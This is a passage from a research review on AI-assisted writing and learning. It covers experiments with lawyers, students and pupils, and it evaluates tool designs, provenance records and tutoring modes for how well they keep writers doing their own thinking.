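The last figure comes from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). It combines senior lawyers, who had at least seven years' experience, with junior ones, though their results differed greatly. Juniors' drafts had improved more than seniors' with the tool. In the unaided review, seniors from the AI group scored 0.45 SD higher than other seniors, but juniors showed no average gain. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, juniors who had used AI got more strong scores and more weak ones. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical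 ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that AI makes people's performance more equal but their skills less equal.

The result for juniors is much less certain than this suggests. Only 24 juniors took the final test, and seven of them had worked without AI. Going by those numbers alone, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 SD in either direction, so juniors may have gained as much as seniors did, or lost a good deal. The experiment's preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), helps explain why the comparison group was so small. It allowed for up to 350 lawyers and made the AI group twice as large as the other, partly to suit Google's goals for acquiring users. Google paid for the experiment, and Autor's six co-authors work there.

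The final test also measured reviewing, which is closer to a senior lawyer's usual work than to a junior's. Juniors may have become better at drafting without AI, but nobody tested that. An AI had written the flawed draft, so lawyers who had spent three months correcting AI text may simply have known which faults to look for.

### What experience adds

Suppose the tool suggests, in a patent draft, that a new kind of door hinge "must" contain a steel spring. A senior lawyer sees that a rival could use a plastic one and deletes the word. A junior may see only a clear sentence and accept it. If this happens several times a day for three months, the senior lawyer gets much more practice in making such judgements than the junior does.

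Autor gives a similar explanation, that only lawyers who already understood the basics of the work could use AI to improve their skills. Issues' *The AI Expertise Paradox* argues that people build expertise through "productive struggle", which senior lawyers had mostly been through before they had AI. Both explanations are plausible, but to confirm them, researchers would have to look at what each lawyer did with the AI's suggestions, not just at test scores.

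Abram Anders of Iowa State University and Emily Dux Speltz studied 38 undergraduates who took a course on writing with AI in 2023 or 2024. One journalism student asked ChatGPT for help with leads, the opening lines of news stories, and found that it ignored the usual rules. The student then explained the rules, supplied a lead they had already written and got more useful comments. A student without prior knowledge of what a lead should look like could not have corrected ChatGPT in this way.

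Anders and Dux Speltz analysed students' written reflections on their course exercises and projects. In one exercise, students had to get a chatbot to produce a convincing falsehood with invented sources, so it is not surprising that they wrote about the need to check AI text. Their reflections can't show whether they thought harder than students who wrote without AI, although news coverage in mid-2026 presented the research as evidence that AI makes students think harder, as in The Jerusalem Post's *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less, study finds*. The researchers do not claim that the students became better writers. Their examples do suggest that using AI well takes judgement, but a student can hand in a fluent essay without using that judgement.

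Beginners can also gain from AI, at least in law. Four professors at the University of Minnesota ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. According to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a podcast episode with one of them, Daniel Schwarcz, students who used AI early did better later, even after they lost access to it. Midwest Frontier AI points out that the other group also had AI, but only as a final editor, so the trial did not compare them with students who had no AI. Those who started with AI may have understood the legal materials better without improving at legal reasoning.

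The result still casts some doubt on the suggestion, made after the MIT experiment, that people should write alone first and bring in AI later. It also weakens the case, based on 24 junior lawyers, that beginners learn nothing from AI.

### Trust, confidence and weaker writers

The students who seem best prepared for AI may be the ones who rely on it most. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, the survey behind the idea of a "cognitive debt cycle", students at five North American universities rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and their habits of thought.

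*Thinking Less, Trusting More* found that students who trusted AI more used it more, and that heavier users reported less engagement. For each standard deviation of extra use, students scored 0.66 SD lower on reflection, 0.41 SD lower on critical thinking and 0.21 SD lower on the need to understand why something works. These sizes should be treated with some caution because a few of the published confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates. For example, the estimate for the path from trust through use to reflection is −0.39, but its interval runs from −0.54 to −0.45.

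Students who enjoyed technology, were comfortable with risk or felt confident with computers also reported less engagement. In the researchers' statistical model, this was mainly because they used AI more. A student whose tolerance for risk was one standard deviation (SD) higher used AI 0.29 SD more and, through that use, scored about 0.15 SD lower on reflection, which is a small difference. The researchers did not test whether the same amount of AI use affects these students more than others.

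Each student answered the questionnaire only once, so the survey can't show whether reliance on AI came before or after weaker engagement. Relying on AI may have weakened students' habit of reflecting. But students who never liked puzzling over problems may also have been the quickest to hand them to a chatbot, or a heavy workload may have led to both. The researchers modeled AI use as affecting engagement because they based the model on a theory in which it does, but the same answers could fit a model in which engagement affects AI use. A better study would question students before they began using AI and again a year or two later, to see whether reflective students who took it up had changed.

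The students in the survey rated their confidence with computers, while the office workers described earlier rated their confidence in doing the task. This difference may explain why the survey seems to conflict with the workers' reports, in which those more confident in their own abilities said they thought more critically. Someone who is comfortable with technology but dreads writing finds it easy to delegate an essay and has a strong reason to do so.

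Weak or inexperienced writers often gain most while using AI, as the junior lawyers did with their drafts, but how much they keep without it is less clear. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Cruces and colleagues in which adults with less education kept some of their improvement on a later task without AI. This is evidence that experts are not the only ones who benefit in the long run.

Even if AI does beginners' skills no harm, it may hide the gaps in them. A supervisor who sees only AI-assisted drafts may not notice that a junior lawyer can't tell a dangerous word from a harmless one, and the junior may not notice either. Autor warns young professionals about this "illusion of competence". Beginners may also be the heaviest users. According to The Signal, OpenAI found that early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives six months after their companies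 adopted its tools. The number of messages doesn't show whether they were asking for explanations or finished work.

### When help gives a writer more say

Without AI help, some people say less, or say it too late. People who type to communicate because of a speech impairment produce about 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in ordinary speech, according to Weinberg and colleagues. At 15 words a minute, a 30-word reply takes two minutes to type, while a speaker would need about 12 seconds. By the time the typed reply is ready, the conversation may have moved on.

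Tobias Weinberg, who trained a model on his own messages, has communicated by typing for more than a decade. He usually shows people the words in large letters on his phone, so that his expression can convey the tone that a synthetic voice would lose. In three months of daily use, he found that the model's personalised suggestions could make his communication more fluent, and that they reflected his multicultural background. His main worry about voice was that the model had learned a better-behaved version of him.

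Someone who chooses a suggested joke in time to make people laugh has more say in the conversation than someone who types every letter of it and finishes after the subject has changed. Authorship in this case depends more on who decides what to say than on who produces the words, so accepting a whole suggested sentence isn't necessarily directive use, even though the assistant worded it.

People who type slowly or have limited movement also have the most reason to settle for a sentence that is only roughly right, because rejecting or editing a suggestion can take them disproportionate effort. In earlier research that Weinberg and colleagues describe, some users of communication devices were willing to give up some authorship for speed when time was short. Others worried that AI would change how they saw themselves, or that people would think them lazy or inauthentic. Weinberg's experience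 doesn't show how common these views are. He can also use a full on-screen keyboard. People who select letters with their eyes could gain more from suggestions, but correcting them could also take more effort.

Second-language writers may have a complete argument in mind but lack the English to express it. An AI rewrite can bring their text closer to what they think. But writers who are still learning English would be less likely to catch a change in meaning, such as when Claude's grammar edit reversed a student's verdict on self-driving cars. In an English course, a rewrite also takes away the practice that the student is there to get.

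These writers also risk losing credit for work they did themselves. The Signal cites Stanford research in which leading AI detectors wrongly classed more than 60 per cent of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. The much lower rate on old conference reviews suggests that error rates vary widely between detectors and kinds of text. A college would need to test a detector on essays by its own second-language students before relying on it.

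Dyslexia makes reading and spelling harder, so a tool that corrects spelling can remove an obstacle that has little to do with the writer's argument. A tool that drafts the whole text may help less than it seems to, because the writer then has to find the mistakes in several hundred words, which someone with dyslexia may read slowly. Having a computer read the draft aloud could make this easier. These are inferences from what each task demands. An experiment could test them by giving writers with dyslexia each kind of help and checking whether the finished text expresses what they meant.

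### Children

The Signal reports that New York City's public schools have barred pupils up to grade 8 from using generative AI in the 2026–27 school year, with exemptions for multilingual learners and pupils with disabilities. The ban covers about 600,000 children. Little direct evidence exists on how AI affects the writing of children this age, because most experiments on AI-assisted writing have involved university students or adults recruited online.

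Several experiments have tested AI with school pupils, but mostly in subjects other than essay writing. Contractor and Reyes's examples include mathematics practice, a high-school programming course, after-school English classes in Nigeria and reading comprehension. By their descriptions, none of the experiments was mainly about composing an essay. They list only a selection, so there may be others.

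The reading experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues comes closest to writing because it involved taking notes. According to *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, secondary-school pupils who relied on AI-generated notes found the work easier and put in less effort, but remembered less than pupils who made their own. In the much larger study of Chinese schools, exam marks fell least in Chinese, arguably the subject closest to essay writing, but the study included no pupils below grade 7.

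Results from adults may not apply to younger children. An adult who has AI write a letter can usually still write one, but a ten-year-old may never have planned an essay around a main point. Bereiter and colleagues found signs that some younger children didn't intend to make a main point at all. If an AI supplies it, the essay will look as though the child has learned to develop one. The child might learn from the example, as adults did from the rewritten cover letters, or might just miss the practice. To find out, researchers would have to ask the child to write another essay without AI.

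## Which tool designs keep the writer in charge?

A child who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with an essay may get the essay's main point from it as well as the sentences. Designers can instead build tools that, for example, offer one sentence at a time, comment without writing any of the essay, or record which words came from the AI. Most of the tools below have had only small tests, and some have had none with students.

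### Five ways to limit a suggestion

Zhang and colleagues, who compared emails, proposals and cover letters, drew five design patterns from the editor they built for that experiment.

| Pattern | What the writer sees | Did the experiment vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Help only on request | Nothing appears until the writer presses a button | No |
| Short suggestions | One sentence at most, which the writer can accept or ignore | No |
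| Matching the writer's voice | Suggestions imitate a sample of the writer's earlier work | Yes, at random |
| Help with the audience | A "coach" called Emma offers help with style and tone | Only together with the type of text |
| Showing the source at the moment of choice | AI text is grey until the writer accepts it, then turns black | No |

Style matching was the only feature tested fairly, and it raised both writers' sense of ownership and the AI's share of the text. Everyone who used AI had the same request button, one-sentence limit and grey text. Zhang and colleagues note that writers kept some sense of ownership in an editor with these features, but the writers might have kept just as much without them. Nobody in the experiment got suggestions that appeared without a request or ran to several paragraphs.

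The untested patterns are still worth taking seriously, because in the experiments with biased assistants, suggestions appeared whenever people paused, and they shifted opinions even among people who accepted none of them. If writers had to press a button to get suggestions, they could at least finish a thought before seeing one. But they may forget that help is available. Someone who relies on typing to communicate and types slowly may also need suggestions to appear automatically, and Zhang and colleagues accept that accessibility can justify this.

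Liu and colleagues' review of writing assistants offers some outside support for short suggestions. It cites several earlier studies in which longer AI text tended to reduce writers' sense of control and ownership. But limiting the length of each suggestion doesn't limit the total amount of AI text. Zhang and colleagues' participants took about 30 per cent of their words from the AI one sentence at a time, and a single sentence can contain an essay's whole thesis.

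The grey text helps only until the writer accepts a suggestion. After that, the suggestion looks like the rest of the text, so a writer who rereads the draft the next day can't tell which sentences the AI wrote. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking AI passages faintly and adding a meter that shows what percentage of the draft is the AI's, though they built neither. They also propose a button that rewords an accepted suggestion to sound more like the writer, but this would make the AI's contribution harder to recognise.

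### Comments in the margin

A student who asks a chatbot what is wrong with an essay usually gets a long answer in a separate window. The student then has to locate each problem in the draft, and may find it easier to paste in a corrected version of the whole essay. AnchoredAI, a tool built by Lou and colleagues, instead attaches short comments to passages in Microsoft Word, as a classmate might. If the student asks where the verb tenses disagree, a comment appears at each place.

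The AI has to quote the passage that each comment is about. The program throws out any comment whose quotation isn't in the document. If the quoted words occur more than once, the program widens the quotation to the full sentence, then to the paragraph, until it matches only one place.

Lou and colleagues gave 22 university students four mediocre exam essays to revise. Each student had eight minutes per essay and revised two with AnchoredAI and two with a chat window. With each tool, one essay needed work on grammar and style and the other on structure and argument.

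| Measure | Chat | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, grammar and style | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, structure | 186 | 69 |
| Share of the essay changed, grammar and style | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 52 | 81 |
| Effort (0 to 100) | 41 | 73 |

Students also felt more in control with the comments and agreed more strongly that they were the main contributor to the revision. One said of the chat version, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." But when the task was to fix the structure, the share of the essay that changed did not differ clearly between the two tools.

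The smaller changes in the grammar task matter because AI edits often go further than the writer asked. But the comments may have helped partly because they were short. They averaged 29 words, while the chat replies averaged 302, so writers using the chat window had more text to paste. A chatbot limited to brief replies might have worked nearly as well.

Lou and colleagues consider the extra effort worthwhile because it kept students thinking about each change, and several students said the same. The experiment did not test whether the students learned anything from the extra effort. Lou and colleagues also conclude that revisions were of similar quality with both tools, but they report no quality ratings.

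### Tools that refuse to supply the wording

Liu and colleagues built Writor, which applies the methods of university writing centres. They interviewed ten tutors from three American universities and turned the tutors' habits into rules for the software. One tutor never gives a student more than four words in a row, because students tend to like the tutor's sentence and want to keep it.

A student using Writor first describes the task, what they want to improve and who will read the draft. Writor proposes five goals, and the student chooses among them or adds others. Writor then highlights passages in the draft and shows up to five criticisms and three pieces of praise beside them. A criticism might be a question, an analogy or a reader's reaction. If the student asks for an example, Writor looks for a passage in the student's draft that already does what the comment recommends. If there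 isn't one, it makes up an example on another subject.

Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers tried Writor, mostly on sample texts, and rated its helpfulness at 3.00 out of 5 on average. They considered its feedback better than that of other AI tools but worse than a teacher's or a writing centre's. However, they were relying on their general impression of those sources and did not compare feedback on the same draft. Those with the most negative attitudes to AI consistently preferred Writor to ordinary chatbots, so sceptical teachers may be more willing to accept a tool if it does not write for its users.

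Writor mostly avoided giving users text they could copy. Of the 25 experts who answered a question about this, 21 said it had never done so. In the other four experts' conversations, Liu and colleagues found copyable text in 5 of 94 exchanges. But the review included no students and no comparison group, so it can't show whether Writor improves anyone's writing.

A tool that supplies no wording can still direct an essay through what it criticises. One reviewer said a very specific comment would make them feel pressured to change the highlighted passage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hope that letting students set their own goals will reduce it.

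Withholding all wording may also limit what writers learn. In the cover-letter experiments, people learned more from seeing the AI's rewritten letter than from practising alone. A student who has never seen a good opening paragraph may benefit more from reading one than from answering another question about their own.

*Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that withholds suggestions until students have defended their argument. The student chooses one of two critics. "Reviewer #2" asks four questions, about the main claim, the reasoning, opposing views and how far the claim applies. "Confused Reader" asks two, about what an outsider would find hard to follow. For an essay on loyalty, Reviewer #2 might ask why helping a friend hide a theft counts as loyalty.

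The student must write a reply to each question. A simple program checks that the reply is at least 18 words long, contains a word such as "because", and uses some of the same words as the question or the passage it is about. If the reply fails, the program tells the student what is missing and lets them try again. After two failed attempts, an honest effort of ten words is enough to get a hint. Replies that pass go to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, which can ask for more thought or suggest revisions in under 130 words. Its instructions forbid it to write a full replacement paragraph.

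Bi and colleagues say this design ensures that effort "provably precedes support", but the program can't prove that a student has thought about anything, because eighteen suitable words may be padding or could come from another chatbot. Only the developers have tested the tool, and they acknowledge having no controlled evidence from students. They cite research by Latifi and colleagues in which questions from fellow students improved arguments more than ordinary peer feedback did. Questions are therefore a promising form of help, but students may put less effort into answering a machine than a classmate.

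### Different help for different stages

Siddiqui and colleagues built Script&Shift, which can generate text but divides the work of writing into separate tasks. Writers draft in blocks that they can move around, and call on different assistants for different jobs. For example, "Idea Ivy" helps with brainstorming, while "Audience Ali" and "Feedback Felix" comment on the draft. Writers can therefore try a new order for an argument without asking for a new essay.

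The researchers gave 90 undergraduates a set of sources and asked for an essay of 800 to 1,000 words on advertising. They randomly assigned a third of the students to use Script&Shift, a third to use a chat assistant and a third to write without AI. Both tools ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Afterwards, the students rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Script&Shift | Chat | No AI |
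|---|---|---|---|
| I felt in control while writing | 6.59 | 3.34 | 5.83 |
| I am content with what I wrote | 6.34 | 2.83 | 5.50 |
| I would be comfortable publishing it in my name | 5.90 | 3.21 | 4.90 |

The gap between the two AI tools is very large, but chat users agreed about as strongly as Script&Shift users that the AI had not replaced their writing (6.07 and 5.97). Some of the chat users' low ratings may therefore reflect annoyance with the researchers' chat tool more than a loss of authorship.

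Two raters also looked for signs of knowledge transforming, in which people rework their ideas as they write. Essays written with Script&Shift contained more analysis (inferences that went beyond the sources) than essays from either of the other groups, but did not clearly contain more synthesis of different sources. The result for analysis is tentative because the raters coded six categories, and the overall difference between groups (p = 0.013) would not meet the threshold of about 0.008 under a simple correction for six tests.

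The essays' average scores were 5.34 with Script&Shift, 5.04 without AI and 4.52 with chat, but scores varied so much within each group that these differences could be due to chance. Students who used Script&Shift's features more often also showed more signs of knowledge transforming, but the features may not have caused this, since keen students may do more of both.

### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

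Writers may produce text similar to an AI's suggestion even if they don't paste any of it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people read an O. Henry short story and complete two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. They measured how similar each response was to the AI's suggestion for that task, whether or not the writer had seen it.

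One measure of similarity divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in the two combined. "Loyal friends tell the truth" and "good friends tell the truth" share four words out of six, which gives 0.67. Similarity averaged 0.093 for people who hadn't seen the suggestion and 0.108 for those who had. The increase is small, but the texts also became more similar in sentence structure and in how positive or negative they were.

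Most of the effect came from a task in which the AI gave a complete answer. When it gave only an outline, word overlap barely changed. This suggests that outlines leave writers more freedom, but the tasks themselves could also explain the difference, since the outline came with a creative task and the full answer with an analytical one. Word overlap is also a poor measure of an outline's influence, because a writer can follow every step of a plan without repeating its wording.

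Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers this similarity as they work. The writer pastes in the AI's output, and bars beside the draft rise or fall as the draft becomes more or less similar to that output. Four students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One noticed a bar jump after pasting in a passage, and another kept trying to push the bars down. A third decided they could use more of the AI's text.

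Four people are enough to show how writers might react to the bars, but not whether the bars improve writing or keep people in charge of it. The easiest way to lower a bar is to swap words for synonyms, which leaves the AI's argument in place. The editor also has access only to the AI text that the writer chooses to paste in.

### Records of how a text was written

*Who Asked for This?* (2026) compares several tools that keep provenance records. Grammarly Authorship marks which text a person typed, pasted or wrote with AI help and can replay the writing session. Humanly also records how people use the AI inside its own editor and produces a certificate. DraftMarks shows readers how a text changed and where individual phrases came from.

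Such records can help writers as well as teachers. In one experiment, people had trouble remembering a week later which ideas were theirs. *Who Asked for This?* argues that keeping each request alongside the changes it produced reduces the need to rely on memory. The record would also show when an AI changed more than the writer had asked for.

Suppose a student's record shows two evenings of typing, an introduction rewritten three times and one pasted paragraph of 120 words. This is good evidence that most of the text entered the editor gradually. It doesn't show whether the student was composing the sentences or copying them from a phone. The pasted paragraph could have come from a chatbot or from the student's own notes. A student could also discuss the whole argument with an AI elsewhere and then type every word.

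*Humanly* (2026) acknowledges some of these gaps, noting that tools tied to programs such as Google Docs often show typing and pasting but miss much of the AI's help. Humanly itself checks for unusual patterns and signs that a program did the typing, but leaves the judgement to a person. A record of the writing process is most useful for starting a conversation. It can also help a student whose work an AI detector has wrongly flagged, because it contains evidence of how the essay developed that the finished text lacks.

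The main objection is that these tools are a form of surveillance. A full replay shows a teacher every abandoned sentence, long pause and late night, which students would normally keep private. People may also write differently when they know they are being recorded, as Tobias Weinberg did even though he had chosen to record his own messages. A student whose teacher might watch the replay has more reason to avoid half-formed or embarrassing ideas, which writers often need to try out.

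Welzel and Vincent also warn that tools like their similarity bars could become a means of enforcing rules, or could lead people to equate good writing with low similarity. One of their four students already ran finished papers through AI detectors and liked the idea of getting the same check while writing, so for that student the bars were partly a way to avoid trouble.

Tools would remove much of the problem if they let students keep their own records and decide whether to share them, or if they summarized how much text was typed or pasted instead of replaying each keystroke. But if most of a class shares its records, a student who doesn't may look guilty, so sharing is voluntary only if teachers don't hold a refusal against anyone.

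### What if the writer opens another tool?

The most serious problem for all of these designs is that a writer can get a finished essay from an ordinary chatbot in another tab. A student can even paste Prober.ai's questions into ChatGPT and submit its answers as the required defence.

Welzel and Vincent ran into this problem in their own experiment. They told participants not to use outside AI tools, but excluded 7 of the 54 people they recruited for apparently using them anyway. The participants were online workers with little at stake. Students might follow such a rule more often if they care about the course, or less often if they face a deadline.

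People may also prefer the tool that helps them least. Chen, Ruan and colleagues tested this with note-taking in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025). Note-taking differs from composing an essay, but it also requires people to select and organise ideas. Thirty students who found note-taking difficult watched three lectures of about nine minutes each. For one lecture, an AI wrote structured notes every minute or two. For another, it summarised what the lecturer had just said, and for the third it provided only a transcript. Students could drag the AI's text into their own notes in all three.

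Students scored lowest on a closed-book test after the lecture with automatic notes and highest after the one with summaries. Yet they liked the automatic notes best because those took the least effort. Welzel and Vincent describe a similar trade-off in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Making people think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced overreliance but made the system less pleasant to use.

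Some writers do prefer to stay involved. Students in Siddiqui and colleagues' study were happier with their essays after using Script&Shift than after using the chat assistant. In the experiment on money and happiness, 12 people refused to have a chatbot generate their essay although they were allowed to. One of Lou and colleagues' participants said that the chat version saved time, but that they would feel better submitting the work they had done with comments. It is easier to say this in a laboratory than to act on it just before a deadline.

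A design can also be useful without stopping determined cheats. Many writers may accept a rewrite simply because the tool offers one, without ever deciding to delegate the essay. Comments in the margin remove that temptation, and opening another program is a more deliberate step than clicking a button. The AnchoredAI experiment partly supports this, because the same students pasted far less when the feedback came as comments. But they had no chat window while using the comments, so the experiment doesn't show which they would have chosen.

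Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests another answer, which is to make the helpful design easier to use. Students did better with summaries than with bare transcripts, so the tool that gave the least help was not the best. Lou and colleagues similarly propose letting writers move between comments and chat. A product could show comments by default and still produce a draft on request, which would give people less reason to stop using it. But writers who often requested drafts would again give up control of their writing.

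A school can choose its pupils' software and supervise its use, but most people choose their own. None of these evaluations followed people for several weeks while they were free to use either a restrictive tool or an ordinary chatbot for their own work. The results therefore show what some designs can do for people who use them, but we don't know how many people would keep using them.

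## Can teaching methods and rules keep learners doing the thinking?

Teachers can't control which tools students open at home, but they can try to change how students use them. Contractor and Reyes identify six experiments in which researchers gave learners an AI tool and steered their use of it in randomly assigned ways, which avoids self-selection. In four of the six, students who received more steering did better on later tests.

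None of the six studies had students write an essay. Two tested students partly on written explanations or worked answers, and one required pupils to take notes.

### A tutor that gives hints

The best-known of these experiments took place in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils either no AI or one of two chatbots based on GPT-4. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" included input from teachers and gave pupils hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

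In the sessions described in an early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils reviewed topics they had already covered in class. They first worked through practice problems with their notes, their textbook and any chatbot their group had, then took an exam alone, without notes or AI.

| Group | Practice marks, compared with no AI | Exam marks, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
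| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17 per cent loss equals 0.19 SD. Contractor and Reyes's figures imply that pupils without AI averaged only about 31 marks out of 100 in the exam and GPT Base users about 26, so a five-mark drop was a large percentage of the average score.

Pupils using GPT Base often asked for a solution and copied it, while those using GPT Tutor were more likely to ask for help or try an answer themselves. Neither group accurately judged how much it had learned. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, GPT Base users felt they had learned as much as everyone else, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done significantly better.

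GPT Tutor withheld answers, but it also used teachers' input, which may have made its help more accurate than GPT Base's. That could explain why its users did so much better during practice, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from withholding answers. GPT Tutor avoided the loss in learning seen with GPT Base, but its users learned no more than pupils with a textbook and notes. The exam results are therefore a reason for a school to choose GPT Tutor over a plain chatbot, but not a reason to introduce either.

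Hamsa Bastani later worked on an experiment that changed the practice problems instead. Everyone in a high-school Python course used the same AI tutor, but some students got problems in a fixed order, while an algorithm adjusted the difficulty for others. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* reports that students with adjusted problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam. The choice of practice problems may therefore matter, in addition to how a chatbot answers questions.

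### Set questions, advice and required notes

The other five experiments tried several kinds of steering. The table includes one by Bassner and colleagues, who tested Iris, a programming tutor, at the Technical University of Munich. The differences are in scores on later tests without AI, measured in standard deviations.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Subject | Compared with less-steered AI | Compared with no AI |
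|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | The tutor's instructions | Mathematics | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Hou and colleagues | The order and wording of requests | Construction | +0.78 | +0.86 |
| Gallegos | Emailed advice | Econometrics | +0.22 | No such group |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Required notes | Reading | +0.13 to +0.14 | No such group |
| Bassner and colleagues | The tutor's design | Programming | −0.06 | −0.07 |
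| Franco and colleagues | Written advice | Esperanto | −0.16 | −0.12 |

*The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. In the study, 95 undergraduates reviewed introductory material on construction, a subject new to them. One group continued with the slides. A second group chose how to use a chatbot based on the course materials. The third had to send the same chatbot five requests about each topic they chose, asking for a short explanation, the two or three most important points, a real-world example, a concept that students often confuse with this one, and the most important misconception.

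On three questions that required written explanations, students who had sent the chatbot the set requests averaged 12.4 out of 18. Those who had used the chatbot freely averaged 10.5, and those who had slides averaged 9.7. The differences on multiple-choice questions could be due to chance.

Hou and colleagues based the five steps on a theory that people learn by selecting, organising and connecting ideas. But the AI did much of this for the students. A student who asks for the "most important key points" of a concept doesn't have to decide which points matter. These students may have written better explanations because they had just read several good ones. The result supports teaching students to ask better questions, but it is weak evidence that the questions made students do more of the thinking.

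The study also did not include a later test to show whether the gain lasted. The paper is unclear about time, saying first that every group had the same time to review and later that the time they spent varied.

A similar approach had no clear effect in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025), in which students on a graduate robotics course used ChatGPT through a structured interface. Students who sent more prompts aimed at understanding learned more, but they chose to send them, so the prompts may not have caused the difference.

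Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested the effect of advice on students in a compulsory econometrics course at a Chilean university, where the marks counted. He built a chatbot from ten semesters of course materials and ran two experiments. In one, he sent some students three emails before the midterm encouraging them to use the chatbot. The emails raised the share who had tried it by 11 percentage points, from 51 per cent, but made no clear difference to their marks (0.05 SD).

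Before the final exam, he randomly chose about half the students to receive three emails with prompts to paste into the chatbot. One prompt told the chatbot to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer and have the student complete each step. Another asked for practice questions without solutions, followed by corrections. The third had the chatbot solve a problem and then look for weaknesses in its own answer.

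Students who were sent these prompts scored 0.22 SD higher than the others, and about 77 per cent of them passed the exam, compared with 65 per cent. Business students received separate marks for written and multiple-choice answers, and only the written answers clearly improved.

However, the emails may also have helped because some students took them as a hint about what to revise. The course coordinators sent them one or two days before the exam and named topics such as the Gauss–Markov assumptions and probit models.

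The share who reported using the chatbot largely as a tutor rose by only 10 percentage points. If those extra students accounted for the whole average gain, each would have had to improve by about 2 SD, which is implausible. Other students must have benefited too, perhaps because they practised better or knew what to study. Because 35 per cent of the comparison group also reported seeing the advice, the effect of reading it was probably larger than 0.22 SD.

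Students may be able to learn to write such prompts. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction helped students in an introductory programming course write better learning-oriented prompts. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four short lessons, ranging from a simple reminder to a prompt-writing exercise with automated feedback. About six weeks later, students could take another test on paper during the final exam. But students who can write a good prompt may still not use it when they are tired and have an assignment due.

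The experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues comes closest to testing writing, though it tested secondary-school pupils' reading. Pupils who had to take notes as well as use AI scored slightly higher than those who only used AI. Taking notes makes pupils select ideas and put them into words, which may explain the gain. But pupils could choose how long to spend on the task, so extra time may also explain some of it.

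The two experiments without gains show that students can use AI better, or do better work with it, without learning more. Franco and colleagues gave students a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. Written advice made them paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but they did no better in the exam. Bassner and colleagues gave beginners a 90-minute exercise in Java programming. Students with Iris and students with ordinary ChatGPT both did better on the exercise than students without AI, but neither group learned more. This result is less certain because the researchers could analyse only 275 of the 452 students randomly assigned.

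### Study modes

The main AI companies now offer their own hint-giving tutors. OpenAI's study mode, Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's learning mode, all released in 2025, ask students questions and work through problems in steps instead of starting with a full answer. When OpenAI launched study mode, students could switch it off during a conversation.

The Turkish results are hard to apply to students at home. Bastani and colleagues assigned pupils to a chatbot for practice sessions in class, but a student using a study mode at home can switch to the same company's ordinary chatbot and get the answer, with no teacher watching.

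An experiment with chess players suggests that the freedom to ask AI for help at any time matters. Contractor and Reyes describe how Poulidis and colleagues compared two AI systems in a 12-week training programme. One gave players tips at key moments, while the other also let them ask for help whenever they wanted. They titled their paper *Self-regulated AI use hinders long-term learning*. Chess is very different from essay writing, but a student with a difficult paragraph is similarly tempted to ask for help too soon.

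In Sierra Leone, Google's researchers randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes either to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Classes that used it scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI. The trial is useful evidence that a study mode can help in lessons, but it compared Guided Learning with ordinary teaching, so it can't show whether pupils learned more than they would have with Google's standard chatbot. It also can't show whether pupils would choose to use the mode. A test by researchers outside Google would be more convincing.

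AI hints and feedback don't reliably raise exam marks, though. In two experiments that Contractor and Reyes describe, Dai and colleagues gave physics students at a Chinese high school AI feedback on their homework over five weeks. In the end-of-term exam, these students scored 0.03 to 0.21 SD higher than students without it, depending on the kind of help, but each difference could be due to chance.

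The 19-university trial described earlier, in which lecturers designed the AI for their own classes, found a clearer gain of 0.32 SD. With results this varied, a college can't assume a chatbot will help students just because it acts as a tutor. It should check how its own students do in supervised exams.

### Writing first and using AI afterwards

Another common suggestion is that students write their own draft before consulting AI. Trying to answer a question, even wrongly, can prepare people to learn from the correct answer. *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) cites experiments by Giebl and colleagues in which people who tried to answer before searching the web remembered more than people who searched immediately. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues on a mathematics platform, students could get AI tutoring only after attempting each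 problem. According to that paper's title, performance and engagement improved without harm to learning.

However, delaying AI can also reduce its benefits. Fischer and colleagues had 334 students in Berlin study two extracts from an economics textbook. Those who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher in an unaided exam than those with only the textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that starting alone is always better, but the experiment doesn't show that reading first did any harm, because those students also had less time with the tutor.

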